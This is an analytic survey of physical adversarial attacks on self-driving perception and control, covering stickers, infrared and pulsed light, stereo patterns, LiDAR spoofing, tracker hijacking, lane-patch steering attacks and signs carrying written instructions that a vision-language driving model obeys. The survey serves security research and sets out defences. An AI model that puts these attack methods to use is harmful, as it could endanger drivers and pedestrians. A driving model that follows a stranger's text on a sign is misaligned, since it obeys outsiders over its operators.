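In July 2017, three groups of researchers reached different conclusions about whether physical attacks threaten a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that such attacks do not. They photographed stop signs from a car, altered 100 of the pictures with three standard attacks on the detector YOLO, and printed the signs on A4 paper. They photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they equated to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres away.

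| Printed sign | Detection rate at 0.5 m | Detection rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, an older optimisation method | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres the two stronger attacks roughly halved the detection rate, but at 1.5 metres they made no clear difference. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would recognise an altered sign in most frames and so would usually make the right decision.

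The experiment supports a narrower claim because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so the result is weak evidence about a detector that works well at that range. None of the three attacks took distance into account. Distance also did not always weaken the pattern. When the researchers attacked a sign classifier instead, the one-step attack lowered its recognition rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. They suggest that these patterns were coarser and so easier to see from further away.

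Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could construct adversarial examples that work under most viewing conditions. The turtle was one answer, and *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) gave another, using a real stop sign. The researchers put black and white stickers on the sign in a pattern designed for a range of physical conditions. A road-sign classifier gave the sign their chosen wrong label, a speed limit, in all laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

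Both answers concerned classifiers, not detectors. In October, Lu's group tested standard detectors on stop signs from Eykholt's group, which had shared its data. Lu's group published the result in a reply titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017).

The qualifier "currently" was needed, because in December *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented physical objects that fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO. The changes to the objects had to be large because a detector draws its own box around an object and cannot place it very accurately, which disrupts the pattern. The original argument was right about the attacks of early 2017 but wrong as a general reason for cars to be safe, since distance and detection only make an attacker use a bigger, more visible pattern.

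### Patches for unfamiliar detectors

An attacker who does not know which detector a car uses needs a patch that works across detectors. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight of each detector during the search so that neither dominated. They also randomly rotated and recoloured the images, and blanked out random parts of the patch so that its effect would not depend on any one region.

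The digital test placed a patch on objects in everyday photographs and measured mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over all object classes. SSD, the only detector in the test that the attackers had not used, scored 56.9 with a plain grey patch, 37.5 with an older adversarial patch and 32.1 with the new one. The new patch lowered the score by about 25 points more than covering the same area in grey.

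Zhu and colleagues then printed patches and photographed them with vehicles and people, indoors and outdoors. They report high success rates but don't give the rates, the distances or the number of trials. These tests show that a printed patch can work, but not how often it does.

The digital scores may also overstate the danger. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, point out that average precision falls when a patch splits one pedestrian's box into several or shrinks it to the upper body. A car would probably still brake in both cases. They therefore count a pedestrian as hidden only if no box overlaps the person. Their patch, designed for this measure, succeeded on at most 52% of images with unfamiliar detectors and 54% with unfamiliar datasets.

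This measure applies a strict test for whether a pedestrian is hidden, but it counts an image as a success if even one person in a crowd passes that test. Cao and colleagues also found that patches trained on images about 600 pixels across work poorly on driving images of 1,200 pixels or more, where each pedestrian takes up a smaller part of the image.

### Infrared light on signs

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) projected an infrared pattern onto traffic signs, which changed how the signs looked to a camera but not to a driver. The attack only works on cameras without an infrared filter. According to the researchers, car makers often leave the filter out because it is expensive and makes the camera worse in low light.

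The attack is black-box, using only the classifier's scores. It divides the sign into squares and shades a random selection of them from the infrared light. It then repeatedly swaps some of these squares for others, keeping a swap if the score improves and swapping fewer squares in later rounds. For the physical tests, the researchers combined this search with expectation over transformation, including blur and misalignment between the pattern and the sign.

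An attacker can also design the pattern using a substitute for the target classifier. In digital tests, patterns made for one classifier fooled a different one in 56% to 77% of cases, counting any wrong label as a success.

The physical tests took place in a basement and a car park at about 1,000 lux, roughly the brightness of an overcast day. A vehicle drove towards the sign from 30 metres away.

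| Goal | Still, indoors | Still, outdoors | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed limit | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Raise the speed limit | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Turn a stop sign into a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hide the sign | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The figures for a stationary camera each rest on ten patterns, so 90% means one failure. The figures for a moving camera are percentages of video frames. They are high enough that the attack could fool a tracker, since in one video only one of 163 frames had a different label from the rest. When the researchers moved the stationary camera to other places in the lane, the success rate for raising the speed limit stayed at 100% in most places but fell to between 50% and 70% in four.

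The researchers used the vehicle mainly to carry a camera. They cropped the frames and ran them through models they had trained on public datasets, and did not test any car's software. For safety, they drove no faster than 30 km/h, at which a car covers 30 metres in 3.6 seconds.

Daylight limits the attack more than speed does. In the digital tests, the attack's success rate at getting a speed limit misread as the lowest one fell from 96% at 10 lux to 41% at 4,000 lux and 5% at 5,000 lux. Direct sunlight is several times brighter than that, so the attack is a threat mainly at night, at dusk and in dull weather. Headlights made no significant difference at 4 to 9 metres.

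Zimmer and colleagues also tested defences against the digital attack, which succeeded 95% of the time without them. Blurring the images reduced the success rate to 68% with one filter and 62% with another. Adversarial training reduced it to 63%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. They cite Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method for adversarial training, which was not designed for large shaded squares.

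PatchCleanser, a certified defence against patch attacks, covers parts of the image and checks whether the prediction changes. Zimmer and colleagues rule it out for signs because covering one digit of a speed limit makes the sign ambiguous even without an attack, and the infrared pattern covers the whole sign.

They propose instead to count the shapes that a segmentation model finds on a sign, since the projected squares add many. This reduced the attack's success rate to 2% for stationary cameras and 25% for moving ones. However, the two settings needed different thresholds, 22 shapes and 9, and the researchers chose both using the same images on which they reported the results. They did not test an attacker who tries to stay below the threshold with fewer, larger squares.

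### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

A camera facing a low sun has to record a bright sky and a dark road at once. To do this, many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them into one high dynamic range (HDR) image. The merging software assumes the light stays the same throughout. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that violates this assumption with a flashing lamp.

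If an attacker's lamp flashes every 10 milliseconds, a 50-millisecond exposure captures about five flashes, while a 0.8-millisecond exposure usually captures none. The camera's software then has to merge images that appear to show two different scenes. The attacker needs no access to the camera or its software and does not have to synchronise the flashes exactly.

The researchers placed seven cameras in a dim room, 2 metres from the lamp, and compared the attack with steady light of equal brightness and with flashes at random intervals. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, as were a third on a Wyze security camera. Most of the others became brighter or lost contrast in places. More than a quarter of the frames from a camera without HDR also darkened by at least half, so HDR merging does not explain the whole effect.

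For the driving test, Domeke and colleagues used a parked car with a comma 3X, a device that runs Openpilot. They placed the lamp 3 metres directly in front of the camera. The attack darkened the area around a traffic cone by at least 50% in 23 of 100 frames. It brightened a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian in every frame, and the pedestrian stood out more from the background.

Openpilot's screen normally showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object was in the way. When the lamp was flashing, it showed no path. The researchers did not observe what the software detected internally, so they did not attribute the missing path to a particular module.

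This position favoured the attacker. A car at 30 mph covers 3 metres in about 0.2 seconds, and a lamp beside the road would point at the camera from an angle. In simulations, the effect weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres. By day, the effect stayed below about 8% even at the closest distance.

Before the camera merges its exposures, the researchers' defence discards any whose brightness is inconsistent with the rest. In 756 simulated night scenes, it removed the corrupted exposure every time and reduced the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. The simulation corrupted only the longest of three exposures, which made the task easier. The prototype also added 109 milliseconds per image, about three times the time available per frame at 30 frames per second, though nobody had optimised it for speed.

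### False distances in stereo cameras

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software looks for the same point in both pictures and measures how far it shifts between them. This shift, the disparity D, gives the distance Z:

Z = f · B / D

Here f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. With f = 700 and B = 12 centimetres, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 8.4 pixels. If the object has vertical stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a stripe in the left picture matches the correct stripe in the right one, but it matches the neighbouring stripes almost equally well, at disparities of 4.4 and 12.4 pixels. These would put the object at about 19 metres or at less than 7 metres.

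*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) used simple repeating patterns to control errors in stereo cameras' depth estimates. The attack needs no machine learning, and the paper traces the weakness to how the cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Neural networks that estimate depth had a similar weakness.

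The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving experiment in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind perceived part of that vehicle as closer than it was. In this real-world test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The tests at up to 40 km/h took place in the CARLA simulator. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, notes that striped fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

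Xing, Cao and colleagues found in *DepthVanish* that repeated textures that fooled stereo systems in digital tests performed poorly as physical patches, so they optimised the intervals in the pattern. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead covers an entire vehicle with a texture that makes it blend into the background in the depth estimate. Its tests included pictures from real stereo cameras.

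Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective. Their own defence uses the similarity scores of candidate matches to recognise and suppress false depths, and they tested it in simulation and on a real vehicle. It should help with fences as well as attackers, because it addresses the ambiguity between matches rather than a list of known patterns.

### Erasing and inventing objects in LiDAR data

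If a LiDAR pulse returns after t seconds, the object is at a distance d = c·t/2, where c is the speed of light. An echo from 20 metres away arrives after about 133 nanoseconds. A simple receiver cannot distinguish a real echo from an attacker's pulse of the same wavelength. An attacker can therefore time pulses to create points where nothing stands, which makes an appearing attack possible.

In a hiding attack, the attacker floods the LiDAR receiver with rapid pulses, so that the real echo is lost among false ones. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as close to random noise, from which software can no longer recover the original scene.

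Newer LiDARs have some protection against attacks, which manufacturers originally added to stop the sensors from interfering with each other. Some randomise the timing of their pulses. Others use pulse fingerprinting, sending a recognisable pattern of pulses and accepting only echoes that match it.

Early spoofing experiments used vehicles that stood still or moved at walking pace, because hitting a small sensor on a moving car is difficult. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a system that finds and tracks the LiDAR, aims at it automatically and fires. They attacked a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h from up to 110 metres away. Their hiding attack succeeded 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres from the target. Stopping from 60 km/h within 20 metres requires braking at about 7 m/s², which is hard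 braking on a dry road.

They also designed a version of the attack that works on sensors with pulse fingerprinting. It sends rapid pulses only while the sensor is scanning the part of the scene the attacker wants to erase. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that reproduces this attack in recorded driving data, varies the width of the erased sector from 10 to 60 degrees because the share of points removed depends on the width. Even a 10-degree sector is about 3.5 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres, which is enough to cover a car seen from behind.

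Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle running Autoware, working at night on a private road. They limited its speed to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. The fast tests were separate from this test with driving software.

LiDAR attacks can also mislead a car about its own position. Many vehicles locate themselves by matching each scan to earlier ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) injected moving patterns of false points that disrupted this matching even in cities and indoors, which have many real features to match and where older attacks often failed. As a defence, they compared the scan-matching result with the motion measured by the vehicle's inertial sensors, which a laser cannot reach. This detected the attacks and reduced the drift in position.

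Another defence works inside the sensor. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a chip that adds a second kind of fingerprint, because adaptive attackers can still defeat fingerprints based on timing alone. Its threat model assumes the attacker knows how the defence works but cannot predict the random values the sensor picks for each pulse. This is a sound basis for a defence, and few camera defences have a similar one.

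Fingerprints do not help against mirrors, however, because a mirror returns the sensor's own pulses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how an attacker can use mirrors to redirect the beam and hide real objects or create false ones, without any laser or electronics of their own.

### Attacks on camera and LiDAR together

An attacker can get past sensor fusion with an object that deceives the camera and LiDAR at once. The object's shape affects both where laser pulses land on it and how light and shadow fall on it in a photograph, so a search over shapes can find one that fools both detectors. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* demonstrated this in 2021 with 3D-printed objects and reported a success rate above 90% across the fusion algorithms attacked.

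*Agent-OBJ* (2026) extends the idea to attackers without access to the model. It shapes three-dimensional objects using only the confidence scores of two detectors, one that uses a single camera and one that fuses camera and LiDAR data. The resulting objects also worked against other perception systems and from different viewpoints.

An attacker can also coordinate separate attacks on the camera and LiDAR. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), Khan and colleagues used an entirely digital simulation of infrared light and false LiDAR points to make both sensors detect a false object with high confidence. They also describe "frustum attacks", in which the false LiDAR points remain consistent with the camera data. On a road, the attacker would have to aim two beams at a moving car and make the false objects coincide in position and time.

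Attacking one sensor is sometimes enough, because the system still has to act when its sensors disagree. For example, a mirror can make the LiDAR detect a false obstacle that the camera does not. Because cameras also miss real obstacles in the dark, the car may brake to be safe. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review of how sensor errors affect a car's motion, says that an attack that hides an obstacle can cause a collision only if the fusion system gives most weight to the LiDAR and the attack continues without much interruption while the target is close.

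### How the experiments compare

The table lists the main physical experiments. Their success rates are not comparable, because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | Distance | Speed | Attacker's knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, printed signs | 0.5 and 1.5 m, on A4 paper | Still | Full | No clear effect on YOLO at 1.5 m, 100 signs per attack |
| Athalye and colleagues, turtle | Varied | Still | Full | Target label in 82 of 100 photographs |
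| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers | Varied during approach | Moving vehicle | Full | Target label in 84.8% of frames |
| Zimmer and colleagues, infrared | From 30 m | 10 and 30 km/h | Scores only | 80% to 99% of frames, ten patterns per goal |
| Domeke and colleagues, pulsed light | 3 m | Parked | None of the software | Cone area darkened in 23 of 100 frames |
| Bhupathiraju and colleagues, stereo | Shifts of up to 20 m | Up to 40 km/h, simulated | How stereo cameras work | Braking after a 0.5 s attack in a real-world test |
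| Sato and colleagues, LiDAR | Up to 110 m | 60 km/h | How the LiDAR scans | 96% success at hiding an object |

The attack with the strongest evidence at normal driving speed targets LiDAR and needs equipment that can follow a moving car. The evidence at that speed is weaker for attacks that need only stickers or a lamp.

Khan and colleagues looked for the same gaps across the literature. From 124 candidates, they selected 48 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and 2025. Most of these attack a camera, a LiDAR or a radar in isolation, and only a few attack fusion, although many vehicles depend on it. Khan and colleagues also criticise the literature for limited real-world testing, short evaluations and a lack of defences that check whether the sensors agree. Their selection probably makes attacks look more reliable than they are, since researchers have little reason to publish an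 attack that failed.

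## Whether a perception error becomes a driving error

A driving system needs to recognise a stop sign in only a few frames while there is still room to brake. In 2023 Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign attacks prevent this, by running them through tracking, planning and control as well as detection.

### Stop-sign attacks on a complete driving system

The researchers printed full-size stop signs with adversarial patterns from earlier studies and filmed them with a phone along the path of an approaching car. They divided the approach, from 45 metres down to 4, into nine ranges and ran at least 400 frames from each through the detector to measure its detection rate at that range.

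The researchers then used SVL, a driving simulator. The simulated car had a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and the type of speed controller used in Openpilot. The simulator always provides the sign's location, so the researchers randomly deleted detections to match how often each attack had hidden the sign on the road. If an attack had hidden it in 60% of frames at some distance, they deleted 60% of the detections at that distance. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

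The most successful of five pairings of attack and detector hid the stop sign from YOLOv2 71.2% of the time, and the other four succeeded between 5% and 53% of the time. At speeds where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, none of the five made it cross the stop line.

The 71.2% figure overstates the pattern's effect. It is an average over the nine ranges, and beyond 20 metres YOLOv2 did not detect the unaltered sign either. Averaged over the same ranges, its miss rate for the unaltered sign was 66.4%, so the pattern added about five percentage points. An attack on YOLOv5, a newer detector, raised the miss rate from 26% to 41%.

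### How few detections are enough

At 30 mph a car that brakes hard needs about 15 metres to stop, so it must know about the sign by then. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLOv3 still detected one of the attacked signs in 90.4% of frames. The car covers those five metres in 0.37 seconds, or about seven frames from a camera that records 20 a second. If each frame were independent of the others, the chance of missing the sign in all seven would be

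0.096⁷ ≈ 0.000000075

or about one in 13 million.

However, a tracker needs more than one detection to confirm a sign. At 20 frames a second, the recommended settings become H = 4 frames to create a track and R = 40 to delete it. If the frames are independent, the chance that seven of them contain no run of four detections is about 14%. A car that failed to confirm the sign in time would confirm it a few metres later, because the detection rate between 15 and 10 metres was 100%, but it might then stop past the line. If the tracker already held the sign, the attack could not remove it in time, because deletion takes 40 frames, not seven.

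Real misses cluster because successive frames are only 67 centimetres apart at this speed, and the light, viewing angle and apparent size of the sign hardly change between them. In the extreme case, where the detector either sees the sign in all seven frames or misses it in all seven, it misses all seven in 9.6% of approaches, more than a million times as often as if the frames were independent. If each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another, it misses all seven in 2.5% of approaches.

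Clustering affects the creation of a track much less than the loss of one, because detections cluster too. In the same extreme case, the chance of never getting four detections in a row falls from 14% to 9.6%. With Apollo's threshold of six missed frames, the chance of losing an existing track within these seven frames rises from about 1.5 in a million to almost 10%.

The simulation deleted each detection independently, so it could not reproduce an approach on which the pattern worked throughout. There were also only ten runs, and ten runs without a violation are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true violation rate as high as 26%. The result shows that these attacks do not work on a typical approach, but someone who leaves a pattern at a busy junction needs it to work only occasionally. If a thousand vulnerable cars pass in a day, a 2.5% failure rate means that 25 of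 them fail.

### An attack designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to two faults in how earlier researchers had designed their patterns. Both concern expectation over transformation, the averaging method that makes a pattern work at many distances.

One fault was to give every apparent size of the sign equal weight. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = f·L/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. For a car at constant speed v with a camera that records η frames a second, the number of frames per pixel of apparent size is

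η · f · L / (v · s²)

The car records four times as many frames around a width of 50 pixels as around 100, so weighting all widths equally gives too much weight to close-up views that last only a moment.

The other fault was to choose the range of sizes without considering the car. Once the sign is closer than the braking distance, the car can't stop in time even if it detects the sign, so hiding it achieves nothing. The distances that matter run from where the detector would first find an unaltered sign to the braking distance. The researchers corrected both faults, printed new signs and repeated the measurements. The table shows how often YOLOv5 detected each sign.

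| Distance | Unaltered sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–40 m | 25.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 35 mph the braking distance is about 20 metres, and the redesigned pattern hid the sign almost completely until the car was that close. The car ran the sign in all ten runs at that speed and in eight at 30 mph. At 25 mph the car could react as late as about 10 metres from the sign, and even a further improved pattern caused only one violation. Over the six combinations of detector and speed in which the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Correcting only the weighting raised it to 20%, and correcting only the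 range raised it to 28%.

The zero violation rate for the original attacks also depends on the car's settings. With YOLOv5 at 35 mph, the original attack caused no violations under hard braking. Under gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker thresholds and 50% with Autoware's. Pedestrians were more vulnerable than signs. An older adversarial T-shirt pattern led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned version in 82%. The researchers give no collision rate for a pedestrian in a plain shirt, so some of these collisions may have been unrelated to the pattern.

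### Misleading the tracker

An attack can also get past the tracker by placing a false box slightly to one side of a real car, which gives the tracker a wrong velocity. Jia and colleagues designed this attack because erasing a tracked object for 60 frames would require a success rate above 98% per frame. If frames are independent, an attack that succeeds on 98% of them would erase the object for all 60 frames only 30% of the time.

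The attack removes the correct bounding box and adds a false one close enough for the tracker to match it to the same object. On 20 clips from a public driving dataset, the attack needed two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames it succeeded nearly every time, while erasing the correct box alone succeeded at most 25% of the time.

An attack could leave a car ahead missing from the tracker's output for 0.2 seconds, in which time a following car at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres. An attack could also make a parked car appear to move into the lane and stay there for two seconds, which gives a planner much more time to brake unnecessarily. Jia and colleagues altered recorded video, so they did not observe how a car would respond in either case.

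### Road patches and lane centring

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) took the car's reactions into account from the start. They attacked Openpilot's lane centring, a driver-assistance function that uses a neural network to find the lane lines and then computes the steering in a separate step. Their attack is a grey patch on the road that looks like a dirty repair and leaves the real lane lines visible.

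A single fooled frame has almost no effect here either, because the software limits how fast the steering can turn. At 45 mph, one wrong frame moves the car at most 0.3 millimetres sideways. The errors have to build up over many frames, and each steering error changes what the camera sees next, so the researchers used a model of the car's motion to predict each new view while they computed the patch.

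In 80 scenarios that Sato and colleagues based on recorded drives, the patch took the car out of its lane at least 97.5% of the time, after 0.9 seconds on average. They use 2.5 seconds as a driver's average reaction time, so even a fully attentive driver would usually respond too late. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. The researchers also replayed the attack's effects in a real vehicle's software, and the vehicle hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials even though its automatic emergency braking was on.

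The researchers never drove a car over a printed patch, because Openpilot would not engage below 28 mph and they had no private test track. There is evidence that a patch can cause a steering error and that a steering error can cause a collision, but nobody tested the whole sequence on a road.

Lane centring is an easier target than stop-sign detection, for reasons mostly outside the neural network. A car can detect a stop sign late and still stop, but it steers continuously, and on a local road an error of 29 centimetres is enough to take it out of its lane. Driver-assistance systems of the time also generally had no LiDAR or detailed map to check the camera's output against. Their main safeguard was the driver, but this attack takes the car out of its lane faster than a driver can react.

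### End-to-end drivers

An end-to-end system may have no separate tracker to filter out brief errors. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists having fewer components as one advantage of this design and the difficulty of interpreting its decisions as a major challenge.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator. They reproduced three kinds of camera interference: blur, which sound waves can cause by shaking the image stabiliser; coloured stripes from electromagnetic signals; and small pixel changes that make detectors report objects that aren't there. They did not interfere with the other sensors. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each collision or traffic offence.

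| Blurred frames | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Transfuser also receives LiDAR data, but it still had 11 collisions when every frame was blurred and two when every 11th frame was blurred, about twice a second. Interfuser has a separate safety controller that restricts its actions, and its performance fell much less under occasional blur. The controller also made it drive slowly, and without any attack Interfuser ran out of time after 74% of the route.

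The other attacks gave erratic results. Transfuser scored 0.3 when the strongest stripes appeared in every frame, 100 when they appeared in every fourth frame, and 21.6 when they appeared in every 11th. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the nine stripe settings, higher than with no attack. The scores correspond to whole numbers of offences, which suggests that each setting was tested in only one drive, and small changes in timing can alter a whole drive. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences could be.

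An attacker can also respond to the car's behaviour. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, put a screen on the back of a car that drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim car. Before the attack, they compute patches that make the victim steer by −18, −6, 0, 6 or 18 degrees. During the drive, a rear-facing camera watches the victim, and software picks the patch to display that best corrects its course. The aim is to lead the victim, without a crash, to a destination the attacker chooses.

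In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked on 34 of 39 routes against both SimLingo, a driver based on a vision-language model, and TCP, a smaller network. Success against SimLingo fell from 12 of 13 routes with one junction to 10 of 13 with three. Not every patch had to work. When the screen changed, SimLingo's steering moved in the intended direction 73% of the time, and the attacker could correct the rest. The attack's main weaknesses were heavy rain and reflections from a low sun.

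These tests assumed that the attacker had the victim's model or a similar one. Patches computed on one version of TCP also worked well on two others, though on only four routes. Sun and colleagues do not report simulated runs with the screen switched off, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the presence of a car in front. They did make such a comparison in an indoor test with a toy-sized car. The victim steered almost straight with no patch on display, while patches for left and right turned its wheels by an average of 20.5 degrees left and 13.1 degrees right.

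### Instructions written on signs

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. DriveLM, for example, answers a series of questions, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, before it chooses an action. Because these models can read signs, they may also follow instructions written on a sign.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with signs that people can also read. When DriveLM ran on GPT-4o, it stopped for pedestrians despite signs that read "Go Onward" and "Proceed", but its decision changed to driving on after the researchers changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign. They therefore searched over the wording, colour, font, size and position, using several images of each scene so that the sign's effect would not depend on one exact view. The attacker needs only the model's answers, not its weights.

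The optimised signs succeeded at least 87% of the time on a real robotic vehicle. On DriveLM, they made the model give the answer the attacker wanted up to 81.8% of the time, but an independent emergency brake might still have stopped the car.

Tracking offers little protection here, because the text stays legible throughout the approach and the model reads it correctly. Adversarial training against small pixel changes does not help either, because the model's error is to treat a stranger's text as an instruction, which a human driver would not do.

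*ReasonBreak* (2026) corrupts the text given directly to a driving model, rather than text in the scene. In its open-loop test, where the model's output does not affect the next input, it searches for the most harmful corruption. In its closed-loop test, it applies one random corruption at each step. The closed-loop test is closer to real driving but uses a weaker attack, so a good result there would not show that the model can withstand an attacker who searches for the most harmful corruption.

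### Defences tested on unaware attackers

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, AD², that warns the car when its camera images have been altered. It compares images from three cameras with overlapping views across two successive frames, because interference tends to make the images inconsistent. The detector has 1.1 million parameters, which makes it small enough to run quickly, and it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly.

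The detector had trained on the same three attacks, though on a different route. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed attackers would not know about the detector. They argue that an attack designed to evade it would need sound or radio signals too precise to be practical. That is plausible for blur and stripes, but it does not apply to the ghost objects, which are digital changes to pixels. An attacker who can make those changes can also account for the detector when calculating them, as attackers did with the patch defences. The researchers did not connect the detector to a driving system, so its effect on collisions is unknown.

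Testing a defence against attackers who don't know about it is more informative when the defence fails, because an attacker who did know could only do better. Sato and colleagues tried five filters against the road-patch attack, including JPEG compression and blurring. At settings that left normal driving intact, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Sun and colleagues tried LGS, the smoothing defence, which reduced successful hijackings of TCP from 13 of 14 routes to 9. In four of the five failed hijackings, the victim had followed at least 98% of the attacker's route.

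### What simulators and small cars leave out

A simulator can repeat a car crash a hundred times, but it only includes the effects that someone has programmed. Wang and colleagues took their detection rates from a real road because rendered images don't perfectly match what a camera records. But those rates came from sunny days, and their car had no LiDAR or map to help it find the sign. Sun and colleagues displayed their patches on a simulated screen, and some of their failures occurred because the simulator software crashed.

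Despite these limits, a closed-loop simulation records what the car does, as in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), which also attacks SimLingo. Without such a test, researchers have to infer the danger. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) placed road paintings in CARLA that were distorted to look like a solid object from one viewpoint. The paintings deceived detectors from about 8 metres away. The researchers calculated that a car at 30 to 40 mph would have 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to react, and concluded that it would brake dangerously. But they scored the attack frame by frame, and a tracker that needs 0.2 seconds of detections before it reports an object would use up a third to a half of that time.

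Tests on small vehicles use real cameras and motors but leave out much of the software. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran ten trials per attack on a robot that follows a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A projector that cast false lane lines on the floor changed the robot's steering noticeably. PGD changed it more, but it was allowed to alter each pixel by about 57 brightness steps out of 255, roughly seven times the usual limit of 8. Running PGD on the robot's own computer also cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so part of the steering error may have come from delay. The robot had no tracker or sensor fusion, and every attack except the projector assumed that the attacker already had access to the robot's software.

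### Does a modular design protect the car?

A tracker helps against brief errors. If one frame in 11 contains a ghost object, a tracker that requires four detections in a row never creates a track for it. Transfuser has no such rule, and its score fell to 60 when ghost objects appeared that often. Interfuser's smaller losses under occasional blur also suggest that a separate safety check helps, although the two networks differ in other ways.

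The protection is much weaker against errors that last. The redesigned stop-sign patterns defeated a modular system because they worked in nearly every frame that mattered. The lane-centring software was also modular, and its limit on steering speed delayed the error by less than a second. Jia and colleagues used the tracker to prolong an error the detector had already corrected.

Replacing the modules with one network therefore removes a filter against occasional errors, unless the network learns to filter them itself or a separate controller remains in place. The size of this loss is unknown because none of these studies ran the same physical attack on both a modular and an end-to-end driving system in the same car.

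## Attacks tried on cars that are on sale

The software in a production car is closed, so researchers usually judge an attack by what the car displays or does. Between 2019 and 2021, several teams fooled driver-assistance products with altered signs, road stickers and projected images. Researchers later tried three published attacks on four newer cars and fooled only one car.

### Altered speed-limit signs

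In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) attacked the sign recognition of an unnamed production car. They worked for Harman, a supplier of car electronics, but had no access to the recognition software, so they trained their own classifiers on photographs of German speed-limit signs. They then used expectation over transformation to compute patterns to fool those classifiers. They kept the patterns to shades of grey so that the signs looked worn or faded by the sun.

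The team expected fewer than 5% of its signs to fool the car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. So it showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres at various angles, and ran the photographs through a classifier it had not used to design the patterns. About 100 signs fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it recognised the unaltered sign. The team picked some of these by hand, printed them and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert.

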